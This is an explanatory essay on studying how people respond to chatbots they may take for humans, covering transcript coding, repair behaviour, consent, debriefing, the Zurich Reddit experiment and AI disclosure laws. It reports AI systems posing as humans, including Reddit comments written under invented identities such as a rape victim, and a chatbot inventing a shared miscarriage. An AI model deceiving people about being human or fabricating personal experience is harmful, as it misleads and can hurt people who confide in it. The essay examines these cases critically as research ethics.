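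Researchers could also test Garfinkel's claim about the machine's half of the exchange by giving some participants ELIZA's replies to their own messages and others its replies to somebody else's. The difference in how much sense the two groups found in the replies would measure what the program's rules contribute. But people may not apply conversational methods to every machine. Martin Porcheron and colleagues, whose work Eisenmann and colleagues cite, argue that people treat voice assistants as devices that take input and return output rather than as partners in a conversation.

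### Coding a transcript

To compare groups, an experimenter has to turn transcripts into counts. The following codes cover most of what a participant can do with an odd reply:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The reply doesn't fit the participant's last message |
| Repair | The participant rephrases, corrects the partner or asks what it meant |
| Accommodation | The participant finds a reason for the odd reply or gives it a meaning that fits |
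| Challenge | The participant asks or states whether the partner is a machine |
| Giving up | The participant drops the subject or stops trying to be understood |

Coders should also note who points out a problem and who fixes it. *A data-driven model of explanations for a chatbot* (Höhn, 2017) uses instant messages between native and non-native speakers of German to model repairs in which one person signals a problem with the other's words and the other explains them. When a participant asks a chatbot what it meant, the chatbot has to explain, but a participant who rephrases their own message can fix the problem even if the chatbot can't explain anything.

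The coding could then work as follows:

1. Separate raters see each reply with the messages that came before it, but not the participant's response, and mark the misunderstandings.
2. Two coders practise on conversations from outside the study and agree on rules for difficult cases.
3. Working independently, and without knowing what participants heard about their partner, they code each participant message before seeing the next line.
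4. The experimenter calculates their agreement before they discuss any differences.

Revealing the transcript one line at a time keeps the coders close to the participant's position. On one of the LYRIC printouts, Garfinkel contrasted the "docile texts" that remain after a conversation with the experience of going through it for the first time. A coder who already knows that the participant later calls the partner a bot may see suspicion in an innocent early question.

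In an invented exchange, a participant types that she has slept badly since her brother moved in, and the program asks whether her brother often moves. The raters mark a misunderstanding. She explains that he now lives in her flat and plays music until two, which is a repair. The program asks what music suggests to her, which is another misunderstanding. She types, "I see, you think it isn't really about the noise. Maybe I resent him." This is an accommodation that credits the partner with an insight. The program then asks again whether her brother often moves, and she types, "Are you even reading this?" When it tells her to go on, she remarks that it's raining and says no more about her brother.

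Four replies didn't fit, and she responded differently to each. Asked only at the end, she might have called her partner useless, and the experimenter would never have learned that an irrelevant question had briefly made the partner seem perceptive. One coder might call "Are you even reading this?" a challenge and the other a repair. People also say this to inattentive humans, so a sensible rule is to count a remark as a challenge only if the participant suggests the partner may be a machine.

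Simple percentages exaggerate how well two coders agree, because most messages contain nothing to code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they read 200 messages. Both mark an accommodation in 30, only the first coder does in 10, only the second does in 20, and neither does in 140. They agree on 170 messages, or 85 per cent. But the first coder marked 20 per cent of messages and the second 25 per cent, so if they had marked them at random, they would still have agreed on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 65 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

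κ = (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.57, the coders probably need a clearer definition of accommodation. The experimenter should report kappa separately for each code, since recognising a question such as "What do you mean?" is usually easier than deciding whether somebody has explained away an odd reply.

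Coders can agree perfectly on a transcript and still miss what participants kept to themselves. Someone who notices an odd reply and lets it pass may type the same words as someone who noticed nothing. Recorded comments like those of Garfinkel's students would help researchers tell the two apart, provided a second group talks without commenting so that researchers can check whether commenting changes the conversation.

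Shah and colleagues used a language model to find suspicions in their 2026 study of helpline chats because two people can't read tens of thousands of conversations. An experimenter who does the same should also have two people code a random sample, and report how closely the model's codes match each person's. The sample should include conversations in which the model found no suspicions, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many it missed.

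### Repair with a human or a machine

Corti and Gillespie (2016) used transcripts to test whether people put less effort into being understood by a machine. All participants talked with the chatbot Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen, and others heard a person speak them. In each group, some knew beforehand that a chatbot was producing the words and others didn't. Knowing about the chatbot made people less likely to start a repair, but so did reading the replies on a screen.

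The abstract of the research article reports that both the belief and the presence of a person had an effect. *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary from LSE, where both researchers worked, reports that only the belief mattered, but the abstract is the better authority. An experimenter who compares the number of repairs in a text chat with the number in a face-to-face conversation should therefore not attribute the whole difference to belief.

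The result has at least two possible explanations. People may feel that they owe a machine less effort, or they may expect the effort to be wasted. That expectation would be reasonable with Cleverbot, which can't make much use of a clarification. To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter could use a program that does benefit from corrections and tell only half the participants that it does.

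What happens after a failed repair is also worth coding. In the thesis that includes this study, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, Corti (2015) tabulates how people responded when their partner didn't repair a misunderstanding. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that people stop treating a partner as competent only after several repair attempts fail. Counting the failed repairs before each participant's first challenge would test this. It would also provide evidence about Weizenbaum's idea of a collapse, which predicts that people try to save the conversation for some time and then abruptly stop.

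Language models make these transcripts harder to interpret, because participants' attempts to repair misunderstandings often work. Ole Pütz argues from examples of repair that such chatbots handle misunderstandings by using the feedback people give them, without understanding the conversation. If that is right, a participant who keeps correcting the model will get better replies and may credit the model with the improvement. A reader who saw only the model's lines would make the same mistake. An experimenter could measure the participant's contribution by removing the corrections from a saved conversation, running the model again from that point, and having raters compare the new replies with the originals.

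### Suspicion on the telephone

Jonas Ivarsson and Oskar Lindwall studied suspicion in telephone calls in *Suspicious Minds* (2023). The University of Gothenburg's *The influence of AI on trust in human interaction* describes one case, in which a scammer thinks he has reached an elderly man but is talking to a system that plays recorded loops. The scammer listens patiently to confused and repetitive stories and spends considerable time on the fraud. Ivarsson and Lindwall attribute this to the convincing human voice and the scammer's assumption that the man was confused because he was old.

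They distinguish two kinds of analysis that people do as they talk. Sequential analysis concerns whether a reply fits what came before, and categorial analysis concerns what sort of person or thing is speaking. In the scam call, the category "old man" explained replies that didn't fit. Once a caller decides the speaker is a recording, the same replies become evidence of a machine, including those that seemed harmless at the time. This is one way belief could collapse all at once, as Weizenbaum thought it might, even though the odd replies had been accumulating throughout the call.

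In *Using chatbots against voice spam*, Sahin, Relieu and Francillon examined Lenny, a bot that plays prerecorded messages to telemarketers and other unwanted callers. Like Garfinkel's counsellor, Lenny can seem to take part in a conversation without sophisticated artificial intelligence. But a salesperson or scammer hopes to make money from the call and has a reason to put up with a great deal of confusion, so the length of a call is a poor measure of how long the caller believes they are talking to a person. Coders would learn more from noting when callers stop attributing the confusion to Lenny's apparent age and start testing whether he can hear them.

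## Deceiving participants: consent, debriefing and the law

Weizenbaum once suggested setting up his system so that he could read all the conversations people had with ELIZA overnight. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalls that people immediately accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some users refused to let him record their conversations. Weizenbaum took the accusations as evidence that people were talking to the computer as if it were a person. But people who never forgot that ELIZA was a program could have objected just as strongly, because a person would be reading what they wrote.

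These users at least knew they were typing to a program. Participants who think a human is answering decide what to reveal based on a false belief the experimenter created. In most psychology experiments, deception is only a means; a researcher can, for example, hide a study's purpose so that people behave naturally. Weizenbaum's experiments on credibility measure the false belief itself, and the better the script works, the longer the experimenter deceives people.

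### When researchers may deceive people

The research section of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, reprinted in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It forbids deception if they can reasonably expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and let participants withdraw their data.

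American ethics boards apply a similar test before they let researchers leave something out of a consent form. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists four conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable to carry out with full consent. Researchers must also give participants the missing information afterwards whenever possible. The minimal-risk condition is stricter than the psychologists' rule, since a study can carry more than minimal risk without being expected to cause severe distress.

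The table applies these conditions to three designs.

| | Announced guessing game | False "human" label | Hidden bot in a real community |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people agree to? | A partner who may be a machine and may lie about it | A study, but with a false idea of who is answering | Nothing |
| Could an honest method answer the question? | This is an honest method | Not if the question is how long unsuspecting people keep believing | Sometimes, with volunteers or existing data |
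| How much harm is likely? | Little | It depends on the subject and the length of the conversation | Hard to tell, because anyone may be reading |
| Can the experimenter explain promptly? | Yes | Yes | Only to people the experimenter can reach |
| Can people withdraw their data? | Yes | Yes | Only if they find out about the study |

The guessing game is easy to justify even though the machine claims to be human, because the judge has agreed to play against someone who may bluff. A false label is harder to justify, and how much harder depends on the conversation. Ten minutes of small talk about films will rarely hurt anyone. In the week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues, participants came to trust a language model more than the human partner, so learning the truth was more likely to hurt them. Experimenters can reduce the risk by choosing an impersonal subject and keeping the conversation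 short, but the results may not apply to the intimate conversations that worried Weizenbaum.

Falsely labelling a chat partner as a machine needs just as much care. People who think only a program will see their messages may write things they would never tell a stranger, and the hidden person writing the replies would read all of it.

### Asking for consent without revealing the partner

The most honest approach researchers can take is to tell participants in the consent form that their partner may be a person or a program. But participants will then try to work out which it is, so the experimenter can no longer measure whether they would have become suspicious on their own.

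As a compromise, Oregon State University encourages researchers to consider warning participants that a study involves deception. The consent form might say, "Some of what we tell you may be untrue, and we will explain everything at the end." People who dislike being deceived can then refuse. This wording doesn't mention machines, but participants who are about to chat with a stranger online may guess that the stranger is one.

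An experimenter could give the warning to a randomly chosen half of the participants to measure how much it reduces the share who believe that their partner is human. With 100 people in each half and a share of about 50 per cent, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The study would therefore have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point drop, but could easily miss a 10-point drop.

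Researchers could also obtain consent well before the conversation. For example, people could join a panel and agree to take part in ten studies over three months, knowing that a program may pose as a person in some of them. By the time of the conversation, many will not be thinking about that possibility. However, people who agree to such terms may be unusually trusting or unusually interested in AI.

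Researchers can also describe the whole study to people who won't take part and ask whether they would mind being deceived in this way. If, for example, 10 per cent say they would, a study with 200 participants would probably deceive about 20 people who would have objected. The survey doesn't replace their consent, but it gives an ethics board some evidence of how participants will feel.

### The dispute over the Reddit experiment

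University of Zurich researchers posted AI comments in Change My View without asking anyone in the community beforehand. The CMV Mod Team (2025) revealed the experiment in *META* and objected that the comments broke the community's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators also objected to the invented identities, such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and to the guesses about users' personal traits based on their posting histories. They added that the researchers' ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

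Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports the university's account of the committee's April 2024 review. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the rules and did not inform users. Pursuit reports that they also told the language models that the users had given informed consent.

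The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and said they had checked every comment for harm. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes their claim that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". BGR reports that they also called the study low-risk and thought it could help online communities defend themselves.

The moderators asked the university to apologize, conduct an internal review, strengthen its oversight and advise against publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with communities before experiments. But it said it had no power to prevent publication. The university also argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. The moderators replied that publication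 would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

After the public outcry, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. They also withdrew public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to that. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

Much of the dispute concerns what counts as harm. The researchers looked for harm in the text of each comment, but even a kind and sensible comment can hurt someone who answers an invented rape survivor with a true story of their own. Checking comments one by one can't prevent that, nor can it prevent harm to the community. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could work without that trust.

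The two sides also disagreed about whether the researchers needed to deceive anyone. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the community's posts. That method is much less intrusive, but it can't show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed their mind. A closer substitute would have been to recruit members who agreed to receive some AI-written replies over several months.

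The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment, although they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. Their refusal would have made the experiment impossible in their community. But if an expected refusal proved that consent was infeasible, researchers could justify deceiving anyone who was likely to say no. Permission from the moderators wouldn't have been enough anyway, since they can't consent for each user.

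### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. The amendment also gave some providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

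The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) includes an example close to the experiments Weizenbaum proposed, in which researchers build an AI system to study whether people can tell it from a human in spoken conversation. These researchers don't have to disclose that the system is AI. If they also use it for another purpose, such as answering students' questions, the duty to disclose applies to that use. Research ethics and data protection law apply in either case.

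The exemption probably doesn't cover a study that simply sends participants to a commercial chatbot, because a product built for the general public was not developed solely for research. An experimenter who builds a separate research system on top of a commercial model has a stronger case, but the Commission's example doesn't settle whether the exemption applies.

Some partners may not fall under Article 50. The European Commission excludes simple rule-based replies from its definition of AI, so ELIZA is probably excluded too. The duty also doesn't cover AI-drafted messages if a human, acting as the main partner in the conversation, properly reviews and sends them. Giving a human the chance to step in isn't enough.

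The law is less certain for field studies. The guidelines don't limit the research exemption to laboratories, so it might cover a research bot that posts in a public forum. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act more narrowly. The Act's separate exclusion for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to try out an unfinished chatbot on unsuspecting customers.

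California's bot disclosure law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to mislead someone in California online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot isn't liable under the section. An ordinary laboratory conversation about films or family problems falls outside the law, but a secret field experiment on whether bots can sell products or win votes could break it. Legislators proposed amending the law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), but a committee held the bill in August 2025.

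Other American laws mainly concern businesses. The California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026), enacted in September, forbids businesses with annual revenue above $500 million from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. A researcher running a field study with such a company would have to follow that rule. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026. California requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. An experimenter planning weeks of friendly conversation should check whether the chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

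A laboratory study with a purpose-built system usually faces stricter limits from its ethics board than from disclosure law. A field study has to satisfy the board, the laws of every place where its readers live, and the platform's rules. Reddit accused the Zurich team of breaking its user agreement, which would have been a problem even if every disclosure law had exempted research.

### Debriefing someone who confided in a machine

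Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about and correcting anything false they came to believe. Under the older principle reprinted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, the investigator should try to remove misconceptions. If there is a good reason to delay the explanation, the investigator has a special responsibility to watch for harm in the meantime.

If a participant tells her chat partner about a miscarriage and the partner replies that the same thing happened to her, telling the participant afterwards that her partner was a computer program corrects only one of her false beliefs. She may still think that another woman had a similar experience, or that someone who had lived through it approved of how she coped. The experimenter has to tell her that no such woman exists and that nobody with relevant experience checked the program's advice. A safer design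 would stop the program from inventing such experiences.

A good debriefing for this participant could go as follows:

1. She answers the staged questions about her partner, since the explanation would change her answers.
2. A person, not a program, tells her who or what wrote the replies, and why the experimenter couldn't tell her earlier.
3. She sees the program working and can type to it herself. This also helps if she suspects that the explanation is another trick.
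4. The experimenter tells her who has read her messages, where they are stored and whether a company received them.
5. She can have her data deleted on the spot without losing her payment.
6. She gets the name of someone to contact if the conversation or the deception upsets her later.

The fourth step shouldn't come as a complete surprise. The consent form can truthfully state that researchers will read the conversation and that outside companies may process it, without revealing who is answering. This would address much of the objection that Weizenbaum's users raised.

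Letting people withdraw their data can bias the results, because those who believed most firmly that their partner was human may be the most embarrassed, and so the most likely to withdraw. Suppose 60 of 100 participants believed it, and 10 of those 60 withdraw. Believers then make up 50 of the remaining 90, or 56 per cent. If the experimenter reports that 10 people withdrew, readers can work out that the original share was between 50 and 60 per cent.

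Debriefing doesn't always undo a false belief. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them false scores, and then explained that the scores were made up. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. A fuller explanation, which also described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, removed most of this effect.

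Most participants will probably believe that a program wrote the replies once they are told, especially if they can try the program. Garfinkel's students were chagrined to learn that their counsellor's answers were random, which suggests that they believed the explanation. But the 1975 result suggests that participants may still feel understood, or keep following the machine's advice, after they stop believing a human was there. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who mistook a chatbot for a human.

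An experimenter could test whether debriefing undoes the effects of deception by telling half the participants the truth from the start and the other half only in the debriefing. A week later, both groups would rate how well their partner had understood them and how far they trust strangers online. If the debriefed group still felt better understood than the other group, the debriefing would not have fully undone the effect of the false belief. If they trusted strangers less, the experimenter would have corrected one mistaken belief but made people more doubtful of other humans.
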